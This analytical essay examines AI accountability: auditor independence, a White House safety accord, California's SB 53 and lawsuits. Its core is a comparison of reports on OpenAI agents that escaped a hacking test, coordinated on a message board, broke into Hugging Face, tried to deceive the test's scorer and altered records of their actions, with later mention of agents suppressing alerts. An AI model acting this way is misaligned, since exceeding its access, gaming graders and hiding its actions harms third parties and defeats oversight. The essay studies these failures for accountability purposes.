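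An exit clause could protect developers by letting them withdraw from an assessment before the evaluators publish, but it would badly weaken the results. Suppose ten companies host assessments and the evaluators find serious faults at four of them. If three of those four withdraw, the public sees seven reports, only one of which describes a serious fault. Readers would estimate that 14 per cent of companies have such faults, when the true figure is 40 per cent. Announcing each assessment at the start would make withdrawals visible, and readers could then treat them with suspicion.

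Evaluators also need somewhere to take a finding that the company ignores. Charnock and colleagues propose making one senior employee formally responsible for responding to the report. Serious or unresolved problems would go to the board or a similar body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the developer would publish its plan for dealing with the recommendations. As these assessments mature, evaluators would take the worst unresolved problems to a government body.

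### Who audits AI developers now

METR does not take payment from AI companies for its assessments, though it may receive free credits for using their models. This removes the most obvious financial pressure, but the developer still decides whether to invite METR back, and an evaluator cannot do this work without access. Of the changes made in Gujarat, METR has the different source of pay but not the outside body that assigns auditors to companies. METR's investigation at OpenAI with Redwood Research, the subject of the next section, also depended on what OpenAI agreed to show them.

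Taxpayers fund government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute, so these bodies do not depend on developers' fees. They may also be able to handle classified information about weapons that a private firm could not. But where no law compels developers to cooperate, they need developers' permission to test unreleased models. Ministers who want AI companies to invest in their country may also be reluctant to see a critical report published.

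Commercial auditors have the strongest reason to please the developer, since it is their customer. They also have experience that research groups may lack, such as checking whether a company's staff follow its written procedures. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) describes a new service from the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, and AIUC, which certifies AI agents. The service combines a standard examination of a company's controls with technical tests of its agents, repeated every quarter. Avani Desai's firm, Schellman, sells AI audits.

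An embedded assessment changes where evaluators work and what they can see, and any of these organisations could carry one out. Anthropic's chief executive has committed to hosting such evaluators on an ongoing basis, but that does not settle who would choose them in later years.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed a two-page agreement with President Trump, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, the chipmaker Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection:

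1. The company sets up controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company acts on them.

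The accord creates no legal duties. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

The accord originally had no deadlines, but the six companies agreed to some when they met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company will hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The commitment to a board review is weaker. According to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies "will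 aim to" have a board committee meet by 31 January to review compliance.

A company can hire its auditor a month before the deadline for its minimum standards, so the auditor may at first have little to check the company against. The company might also ask the auditor to help write the standards. That would create one of the conflicts Desai warns about, in which a firm reviews controls it helped to design.

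The accord uses the word "independent", but as Desai points out, it does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how auditors should handle conflicts of interest. One company could hire a large team with access to its internal systems while another bought a brief review of its paperwork, and both would have kept the promise. Schellman would probably gain customers from stricter standards, but Desai's criticism is accurate.

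Under the reported terms, the auditor gives its findings to the board committee and has no duty to show them to anyone else. This could still make the companies safer, since directors can order fixes without waiting for public pressure, but it gives outsiders very little evidence. In January, outsiders may be able to confirm that all six companies have hired an auditor, though a company with poor controls can hire one as easily as a company with good controls.

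### Should developers pay their own auditors?

The best argument for letting developers hire and pay their auditors is speed. A company can sign a contract within weeks, while a public scheme needs a fund, rules and someone to run it, and models may change several times before it starts. The developer also knows which skills the work requires, and an auditor it works with for years doesn't have to learn its systems from scratch for each audit.

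Defenders of this arrangement can also point to finance, where companies have long paid the auditors who check their accounts. An auditing firm with many clients has a reputation to protect, and a scandal could cost it more than any one client is worth. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation works better in markets with a few large firms, but they think recent American history shows that reputation without oversight does not keep reporting reliable.

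Strobl and Xia (2011) compared two credit-rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more where the agency paid by companies seemed to have more business at stake. This fits the pattern in Gujarat, though it does not prove that payment caused the difference.

Finance is also an incomplete precedent for the White House accord, because American auditors have an overseer. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a non-profit corporation decides which firms may audit public companies, investigates them and can fine them. Even after the accounting scandals that led to the law, Congress did not require companies to change auditors regularly, although three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission spoke in favour of such a rule.

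Desai proposes minimum qualifications for AI auditors, published methods, disclosure of conflicts of interest and independent reviews of audit quality, with requirements that smaller developers can afford. Her proposals would not change who pays the auditor. Accreditation would exclude incompetent firms and make reports easier to compare. But it would not necessarily make auditors honest, since the auditors in Gujarat who falsely reported 29 per cent of readings were already officially certified.

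Pooled payment would go further. Developers would pay a levy into a common fund, and an independent body would assign accredited auditors, pay them from the fund, and pay others to repeat part of their work. Companies of this size could afford it. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit giving moderate assurance would cost $1 million or more. At that price, auditing all six signatories once and repeating a fifth of the work would cost at least $7.2 million.

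Developers could reasonably object to admitting strangers to their most secret systems. International nuclear inspections offer a partial answer, since countries have to consent to each inspector, partly to protect industrial secrets. An AI developer could have a similar right to reject an auditor, but only for a stated reason such as ties to a competitor. If the right were unlimited, the developer could keep rejecting auditors until it got a lenient one.

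The overseer could also become too close to the industry, especially if its budget depended on the companies' goodwill. Duflo and colleagues warn that even in Gujarat, the people who repeated the readings might eventually have colluded with the auditors. An overseer would therefore need to publish its own error rates and the reasons for its assignments.

The case for pooled payment seems stronger overall, but it does not justify delaying audits until a perfect scheme exists. A developer that pays its own auditor can still give up much of its leverage. It can sign a multi-year contract that it cannot cancel over a bad report, pay the fee in advance, announce the scope when work begins and give the auditor the right to publish. These terms would be a small burden for a well-run company but risky for one with serious faults to hide.

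## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident: company accounts compared with an outside investigation

In late July 2026 OpenAI gave a group of outside investigators only some of these terms. Earlier that month, its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from each other, but they communicated on an improvised message board, reached the internet, and between 11 and 13 July ran code on Hugging Face's servers and copied private data.

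Outsiders can rarely compare a developer's account of an internal failure with another account. In this incident, Hugging Face, the victim, had its own logs, and OpenAI let three researchers read many of the agents' records.

### Four accounts

Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew whose model had attacked it. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible, and called its findings preliminary. OpenAI published a full technical report on 26 August. On the same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported their findings for METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

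| Question | OpenAI, 21 July | Hugging Face, 16 July | OpenAI, 26 August | Wijk and colleagues, 26 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which models took part? | GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable "pre-release" model | Unknown | Mainly an internal research model, with GPT-5.6 Sol | About 95% research model, 5% GPT-5.6 Sol |
| How many agents? | No number | No number | No number | About 1,200 used the message board; about 700 joined the attack |
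| What did they want? | The test's solutions | Not stated | The test's solutions | Mainly to learn how the test was scored, so they could trick the scorer |
| What did they reach at Hugging Face? | Test solutions in a production database | Some internal datasets and several credentials | 41 production servers and four private code repositories, among other things | Relied on the two companies for technical details |
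| When did OpenAI notice? | No date | Not covered | Early signs from May; an alert on 19 July; the link to Hugging Face on 20 July | Outside the agreed questions |
| Did training contribute? | Not mentioned | Not covered | Yes, it had rewarded similar behaviour | Outside the agreed questions |
| Did agents alter records of their actions? | Not mentioned | Not covered | They tried, but did not affect the logs its graders and monitors see | Yes, on a small scale, in about 7% of transcripts |

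Hugging Face's first disclosure is a useful check on the later accounts because OpenAI could not have influenced it. That disclosure reported more than 17,000 recorded events and movement through several internal systems over a weekend, and OpenAI's later timeline is consistent with both. Hugging Face's longer post-mortem, published in late July, was less independent because OpenAI contributed to it (Fortune, 2026), but it was easier to check. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that it included code and evidence from the company's systems. OpenAI's technical report was almost all text and left out the prompt its researchers gave the agents.

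OpenAI's first statement was prompt, coming a day after the company found the connection, but it was incomplete in a way that flattered OpenAI. The company wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally", which a reader could easily take to mean that OpenAI had caught the attack in progress. According to its August report, the alert was about activity inside OpenAI's own systems and came on 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended and three days after Hugging Face had gone public. OpenAI recognised its part in the break-in only after it asked Hugging Face to revoke stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructed this from a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference on 5 August.

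### One agent or 700

Both companies' early wording suggested a single attacker. OpenAI's first statement mentioned "an AI agent", and Hugging Face's post-mortem, as quoted in *Hugging Face Publishes a Technical Writeup of the OpenAI Autonomous Exploit*, described "an autonomous AI agent driven by a combination of OpenAI models". An agent is one running copy of a model with its own task, so two models can run as hundreds of agents. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) contrasted the new figure of roughly 700 with the "one or two agents" people had previously assumed.

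OpenAI's technical report described a "collective" of agents but did not give its size. The company told the press that the outside investigators' figure was accurate. Without their investigation, the public might still not know the collective's size.

The figure of 700 agents is an estimate. Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts and flag every agent that attacked Hugging Face or clearly helped the attack, for example by searching for leaked credentials. Some of those agents may have taken part only briefly. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models under investigation. The researchers found that it made mistakes and judged the agents too charitably, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. But even if the estimate were far too high, hundreds of agents would still have been involved, and the researchers also traced individual messages to the agents that wrote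 them.

### Where the August reports disagree

OpenAI says the agents broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of starting to communicate, more than two days before the break-in. The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the answers, and they hoped Hugging Face's data would help them deceive it. This explanation fits the order of events better than OpenAI's, and it is based on the reasoning the agents wrote down at the time. It is also less flattering to OpenAI, because trying to deceive a scorer sounds worse than looking up answers.

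The reports also seem to conflict about altered records. Both could be right if OpenAI's monitors read logs other than the transcripts it gave the investigators, but neither report settles this. Smaller mismatches include the number of exposed Hugging Face credentials, which OpenAI puts at 14, while the investigators mention two.

A joint review before publication might have cleared up these points. OpenAI had read several drafts of the investigators' report by 26 August, but the investigators had not seen OpenAI's report, and checking its claims was outside their task. The release of both reports on the same day therefore does not mean that the investigators endorsed OpenAI's version.

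### The investigators' terms

| Term | What the two sides agreed or did |
|---|---|
| People | Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist |
| Time | Six days on OpenAI's premises, in three visits between 29 July and 16 August |
| Period studied | 26 June to 13 July, as defined by OpenAI; nearly all the evidence dates from 7 July or later |
| Scope | Seven agreed questions |
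| Evidence | About 1,300 transcripts, 1.2 million message-board entries, and conversations with nine OpenAI researchers |
| Money | No payment, but free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000 |
| Publication | The investigators could describe the scope and terms; OpenAI could redact any other non-public information |

The seven questions were which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, how they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question to be included. All seven concerned the agents or the test, not decisions by OpenAI's staff. The two sides explicitly excluded the company's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes.

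They also excluded the question of how the behaviour arose in training. The Decoder reported that METR had recently argued this should be a central question in any such investigation. OpenAI addressed it in its own report, but nobody outside the company checked its answer.

OpenAI had reasons for the dates it chose. By its account, an agent first gained administrator access to the internal software server on 26 June, and the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face was on 13 July. But those dates left out the agents' first use of message boards, in May, and most of their later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems.

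The investigators' evidence improved a great deal as their work went on. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit, and at first supplied about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more. The investigators warned in their drafts that this selection probably covered only a minority of the attack. OpenAI repeated their analysis on a larger sample, estimated that the selection covered roughly 30 per cent of the attack, and invited them back to study about 1,200 transcripts chosen by a simple search, including some they already had. They learned only on that third visit that agents had succeeded in altering some records.

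To test whether the new set of transcripts was complete, the investigators picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked in the set for the agents that had written them. They found the agents behind 99 of the messages. If 5 per cent of all messages had come from agents missing from the set, the investigators would have matched 99 or more less than 4 per cent of the time. However, OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts, so the test could not detect an agent whose transcript and messages had all been removed. The investigators saw no sign of such a removal, and it would have been difficult to do without leaving traces because hundreds of agents were replying to each other.

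### The redaction statement

Wijk and colleagues state at the start of their report that, except where they note it, "OpenAI redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions." This statement guards against silent cuts. OpenAI had the right to remove information, but if the investigators had found that agents took customers' data and OpenAI had insisted on removing that finding, the statement would no longer have been true. The investigators would have had to mark the cut in the text or warn readers at the start that something important was missing, and either would have invited questions.

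The safeguard depends on the investigators controlling the statement. The published terms protect their right to describe the scope and terms of the work, but do not specify what would happen if OpenAI objected to an unfavourable statement. Several OpenAI researchers also knew what the investigators had seen, so any of them could expose a false statement.

A clean statement covers only information that the investigators had and OpenAI removed, not information that OpenAI never showed them or that lay outside the seven questions. It also depends on the investigators' judgement of what is important. For example, OpenAI removed some details of how it had trained the research model and limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, down from more than 100 in the private version. The investigators may be right that none of this affected their conclusions, but a reader interested in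 the model's training might have wanted the missing details.

The redaction statement also doesn't cover changes to structure, emphasis and tone, which the investigators made in response to OpenAI's comments on the drafts, along with correcting errors. A footnote reveals more about the pressure on them than the redaction statement does. In it, they write that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions.

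These terms were still an improvement on earlier ones. When METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's safety tests of an open model, a nondisclosure agreement required it to submit its post for OpenAI's "review and approval". A company with that power can block a report without readers ever learning that it existed. In 2026, four weeks before the report appeared, OpenAI announced the investigation and the plan to publish its findings, so people would have noticed if the report had been abandoned.

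### Was it independent?

Critics argue that calling the investigation "independent" gives OpenAI too much credit, because METR and Redwood depend on the company's goodwill for future access and free use of its models. They say OpenAI got the good publicity of an outside investigation without the scrutiny. Wijk and colleagues consider the exercise "an excellent precedent". They point out that OpenAI brought them in during its own inquiry, gave them unredacted transcripts and supplied more data when they asked. They also have an interest in calling it a success, because they hope to do more of this work.

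The investigators' report is fairly good evidence that OpenAI did not dictate the findings. It gave a number that OpenAI had left out, offered a less flattering motive and reported altered records. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, thezvi (2026) found the investigators' report astonishing, after being disappointed by OpenAI's report, which he thought mostly confirmed what people already knew.

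The critics have a stronger case on scope. OpenAI chose the dates and had to approve every question, and the investigation did not examine its managers' conduct. It is reasonable to call the findings about the agents independent, within the limits the investigators describe, but it would be misleading to say that outsiders independently investigated OpenAI's handling of the incident. OpenAI could have answered much of the criticism, without exposing any more of the model, by adding one question about the earlier warnings and letting the investigators read its report before publication.

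### What OpenAI's admissions are worth

Most of what the public knows about those warnings comes from OpenAI. In its technical report, OpenAI admits that an internal team saw an agent using a message board in late May, around the time agents were getting online without permission. On 27 June a security alert led staff to similar activity, and the on-call team advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July staff found that someone had taken administrator control of an internal software server. OpenAI shut the server down, made repairs, and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The agents that attacked Hugging Face started running that day.

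OpenAI also admits that it rewarded some of this behaviour in training. In one training run, agents increasingly probed systems they were not supposed to touch, and some received positive rewards for tasks they completed that way.

These admissions are easy to believe because they damage OpenAI's own interests. Whether they make the rest of the report more believable depends on whether OpenAI could have kept the failures secret.

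Suppose a candid company would disclose a missed warning 90 per cent of the time. A less candid company that expected someone else to reveal the warning might disclose it 60 per cent of the time, to get its own version out first. A reader who initially thought the company was as likely to be candid as not would then raise that estimate from 50 per cent to only 60 per cent after the disclosure. If the less candid company expected the warning to stay secret and disclosed it only 20 per cent of the time, the same disclosure would raise the estimate to about 82 per cent.

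OpenAI was under considerable pressure. Executives across the industry had called for more details in July, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reported that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company that week and that other states had asked it to preserve documents. Hugging Face's records already showed that the attack had gone on for days, so OpenAI deserves little credit for admitting that it noticed late. The evidence about the on-call team's decision and the rewards in training, however, was inside OpenAI and outside the investigators' seven questions. A subpoena or an employee might eventually have revealed it, but OpenAI's disclosure of both in August looks at least partly voluntary and is modest evidence of candour.

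OpenAI also claims in the report that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, and that the safeguards in its products can make this kind of behaviour over 100 times less likely. Both claims favour the company and rest on its own tests, run after the event, so OpenAI could be overestimating its fixes even though it was candid about its past failures.

OpenAI judges its own conduct more mildly than the facts in its report warrant. It concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and says that the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents had not grasped the significance of the message board. But staff had evidence of a serious compromise by 5 July, and the tests were running again two days later. OpenAI covers the restart in a single sentence, without saying who approved it or what they knew. It says it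 is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents. Outsiders can be fairly sure that OpenAI missed the warnings, but they cannot be sure why until it publishes more.

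## Legal penalties for false statements, and protection for insiders

OpenAI decides how much of its internal review to publish, but a state can order it to hand over documents. City & State PA (2026) reported that in August 2026 a group of state attorneys general told Sam Altman in a letter that OpenAI "may have violated State and federal law". The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena requiring the company to respond to an investigation of its oversight and safeguards.

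The law can discourage false statements by raising both the chance of exposure and the loss that follows. Subpoenas and protection for employees who speak up make exposure more likely, while fines and court orders add to the loss.

### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places most of its duties on companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework that describes their approach to ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the precautions that follow, the use of third parties, and the risks of using models internally.

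The company chooses its own thresholds and precautions. It can change them, but must publish and justify any material change within 30 days. With each new model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. It can publish these summaries in a system card.

The law also bans "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk, how a company manages it, and whether the company follows its framework. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident, such as an unsupervised cyberattack by a model, will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The ban therefore doesn't cover most of the claims in a system card. Anthropic's assurance that it did not train Claude on users' conversations doesn't concern catastrophic risk, so Mestre could not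 use SB 53 to test it.

A statement is exempt if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. Without the second condition, the threat of a fine would hardly affect companies that are sincere but wrong. A developer that believes in its safeguards but has never tested them might fail that condition, so it has a reason to test them before making claims about them. Failing to follow the framework is a separate violation, and the text contains no good-faith exception for it.

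Companies may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. They must also keep the full version for five years, so an investigator can later compare it with the published one.

Legislators weakened the bill before it passed. A California Legislature analysis lists changes that cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million per violation and made risk assessments of internal use confidential. An earlier version would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The final law does not require these audits, and only the state attorney general can sue for the fine.

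### The Hugging Face attack and the duty to report incidents

Under SB 53, developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event count:

1. Someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights without permission, and this results in death or injury.
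2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The attack on Hugging Face probably met none of these definitions. Nobody has reported a death or injury from it. It was an unsupervised cyberattack, but the known damage is far below the scale of a catastrophic risk.

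The fourth definition is the hardest to rule out. Wijk and colleagues found that agents altered some records and intended to deceive the scorer in a test meant to measure hacking, not deception. However, OpenAI maintains that the changes did not affect the logs its graders and monitors see, and lawyers could dispute what shows a "materially increased" risk. The public cannot find out from the state whether OpenAI filed a report, because California exempts these reports from its public records law.

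According to the California State Assembly, a late amendment limited some categories of reportable incidents to those that cause actual harm. This spares companies and officials many trivial reports, but it excludes near misses. Hundreds of AI agents that break into a company and hurt nobody reveal much the same weaknesses as agents that break into a hospital. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, concludes that California still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

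### New York, Illinois and the European Union

California's SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, according to *Trust but Verify*. The table compares SB 53 with New York's RAISE Act and the EU's rules for the most capable general-purpose models. For the RAISE Act, it uses the terms New York's governor announced at signing in December 2025.

| | California | New York | European Union |
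|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice, depending on the harm |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

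The EU AI Act allows fines for giving the regulator incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. California's ban on false statements also covers what a company tells the public, so it is more useful to someone reading a system card.

The EU goes further than California on outside checks. Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice agree to have independent evaluators assess their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already found safe enough or the company cannot find a qualified evaluator. California only requires a company to describe its approach to using third parties. Even the EU's requirement concerns the model's risks, so an evaluator could fulfil it without checking whether the company's account of its own conduct was true.

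### The Midas Project's complaints

The first public dispute over SB 53 arose less than six weeks after the law took effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that Altman said was the first to reach the "high" level of cybersecurity risk in the company's Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a campaign group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards that the framework required. Those safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

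OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It interprets the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only when a model combines high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intent in the new model's system card. OpenAI has no definitive test of long-range autonomy, so it relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts, who concluded that the model lacked this ability.

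The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and found them unambiguous.

OpenAI's reading may be sincere, as the original sentence may just have been poorly worded. But the company announced this narrower reading alongside the model, when it allowed OpenAI to release without the safeguards. Under SB 53, OpenAI could instead have amended the framework openly and published its reasons. If the clarification was really a change, the law required OpenAI to do that within 30 days.

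The second complaint, in September, depends less on interpretation. In May, OpenAI had published a Frontier Governance Framework, the document SB 53 requires. In it, the company committed to assess each new model and give it a tier from one to three for each of four kinds of risk: cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological and similar weapons. According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. The Midas Project counts at least three violations.

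OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance. It said that its approach is founded on the Preparedness Framework, under which it had published assessments of these models, and that the newer document explains how its practices meet legal requirements. The Midas Project answers that the Preparedness Framework includes no assessment of loss of control.

Anyone can check that the system cards omit the tiers, but outsiders cannot see whether OpenAI assigned them privately. If it did not, it seems to have departed from its framework. Even if it did, it had to publish a summary of the results, and a court would have to decide whether the Preparedness Framework assessments were an adequate substitute.

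No court has ruled on either complaint. The Midas Project cannot bring a case itself, and in February the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

### Whether penalties encourage vague promises

Critics of liability argue that it punishes companies for being specific. Suppose one developer promises to test every model for loss of control and publish a tier, while another promises to "consider loss-of-control risks where appropriate". Only the first can easily break its promise. SaferAI's scoring of safety frameworks gave more credit for "we will" than for "we may consider", but liability gives a company's lawyers a reason to prefer "we may consider".

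The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute gives this argument some support. OpenAI's commitment was specific enough for a campaign group to challenge, and OpenAI defended itself by interpreting the commitment more narrowly. Other developers could learn to write commitments that they would not need to narrow later. But one dispute does not show that companies have become vaguer overall, and OpenAI still published a detailed list of risk tiers three months after the group's first complaint.

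Rules about minimum content can limit the problem. OpenAI's four categories match the four in the EU's Code of Practice, so outside rules probably explain why OpenAI promised to assess loss of control, which its main framework did not assess. SB 53's list of ten subjects has a weaker effect. A company must address every subject but can do so in general terms, because the law requires it to describe only how it "approaches" each one.

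A stricter rule could require companies to name the test that triggers each safeguard, the result that counts as a trigger, and the person who decides in unclear cases. Before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI would have had to explain how it measured long-range autonomy, when it could not yet know which answer would suit it. But detailed rules become outdated quickly, and *Trust but Verify* warns that acting too early could entrench ineffective policies. Legislators can reduce that risk by specifying what companies must disclose while letting each company choose its own tests, triggering results and decision-makers.

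### Cases under older laws

Attorneys general have also sued under consumer-protection and nuisance laws that predate modern AI. Courts have not yet ruled on these claims.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public by assuring them that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments. He alleges that the company in fact broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models. The complaint's cover page cites California's unfair competition law and its public nuisance law. Under the unfair competition law, the state has to prove only that the public was likely to be misled, not that the company meant to deceive.

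Some of these allegations rest on facts that OpenAI has admitted. It disclosed in August that staff had seen warnings and restarted the tests two days after finding a serious compromise. Bonta attributes such conduct to a culture at OpenAI that puts growth before safety, but this is an inference, which the company can contest.

According to a new claim, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If so, the investigation has already produced a figure relevant to judging the company's safety claims. But "lost control" could describe anything from one agent opening a forbidden web page to a repeat of the Hugging Face incident, so readers need to know how OpenAI counted.

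Bonta also alleges that OpenAI obstructed his investigation by answering subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. A subpoena is stronger than a journalist's question, but a company can still resist it for months.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He cited the detailed technical and independent reports, the stronger safeguards, and a new framework for identifying when agents depart from instructions, and said OpenAI would keep working with the attorney general. If the whole industry shares the problem, OpenAI's failures might be more understandable, but that has no bearing on whether its assurances were accurate.

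The complaint also needs checking against other evidence. Bonta writes that OpenAI claims it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, but in OpenAI's published timeline, an alert inside its own systems came first.

Bonta relies partly on OpenAI's own disclosures, including, as Boone notes, its October report that internal agents could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Other companies may conclude that disclosing their failures exposes them to penalties. SB 53 limits their ability to stay silent by requiring some reports, but much of what outsiders know about OpenAI's failures came from disclosures the law did not require. To protect such disclosures, attorneys general could seek, and courts could impose, smaller penalties on companies that promptly report their own faults.

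In its suit, filed on 1 June, Florida accuses OpenAI of falsely assuring people that ChatGPT was safe while it encouraged self-harm and violence, and of playing down dangerous errors, Fortune (2026) reports. The ten counts include deceptive trade practices and fraudulent misrepresentation, according to PPC Land (2026), and the state also seeks to hold Altman personally liable. OpenAI did not immediately respond to the Associated Press in June. In October, answering similar suits from other states, it said it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving the model.

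In its complaint, the Florida Attorney General claims personal knowledge of the defendants' public statements and alleges everything else "upon information and belief". Most outsiders are in the same position. But if the case goes ahead, Florida can demand internal documents and question staff under oath, which no campaign group can do.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices anywhere in the United States. In 2025 it settled a case against Workado, which had advertised a detector of AI-written text as 98 per cent accurate. The FTC alleged that the detector was 53 per cent accurate on general text. Workado's claim was easy to challenge because it included a testable number.

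The FTC's current investigation involves broader claims, and the agency has subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer-protection violations, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). According to Axios, Anthropic has said the investigation could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models. A subpoena is a demand for evidence, and the FTC has not announced any finding against either company.

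### Whether the fines are large enough

SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million is small for the companies it covers. Even a developer just above the $500 million annual revenue threshold takes in that much in less than 18 hours. OpenAI was spending that much every two days to search its own records for further incidents.

A fine also deters less when the company may never have to pay it. Suppose a false statement has a 50 per cent chance of coming to light, the attorney general sues in half of those cases, and the state wins 40 per cent of its suits. The company then has a 10 per cent chance of paying, so a $1 million fine would deter only lies worth less than $100,000 to the company. The original $10 million maximum would have deterred lies worth up to $1 million.

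At the same odds, the state would have to prove more than 500 separate violations of SB 53 to deter the $50 million lie in the earlier example. The EU's limit is much closer to what deterrence would require. A company with $10 billion in yearly revenue would face a fine of up to $300 million, which at those odds is enough to deter a lie worth $30 million.

Older laws may carry larger penalties than SB 53, depending on how courts count violations. Florida is seeking up to $10,000 per violation. If a court counted each of 50,000 misled users as a separate violation, the maximum would be $500 million. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices he alleges, in addition to paying penalties.

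Companies have reasons to obey SB 53 besides the size of the fine. A public ruling that a company lied about catastrophic risk could drive away customers and investors, and directors may dislike breaking the law whatever the penalty. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged February violation "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little. An outsider should therefore give a statement covered by SB 53 somewhat more weight than the same statement made before 2026, but less weight than one an auditor has tested.

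### What employees can reveal

If 20 employees know that a company's statement is false, and each has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 18 per cent. Legal protection that raised each person's chance to 5 per cent would raise the chance of at least one report to about 64 per cent. The real figures would differ because colleagues influence one another, but a small change in each person's willingness to speak can matter more than a large change in the fine.

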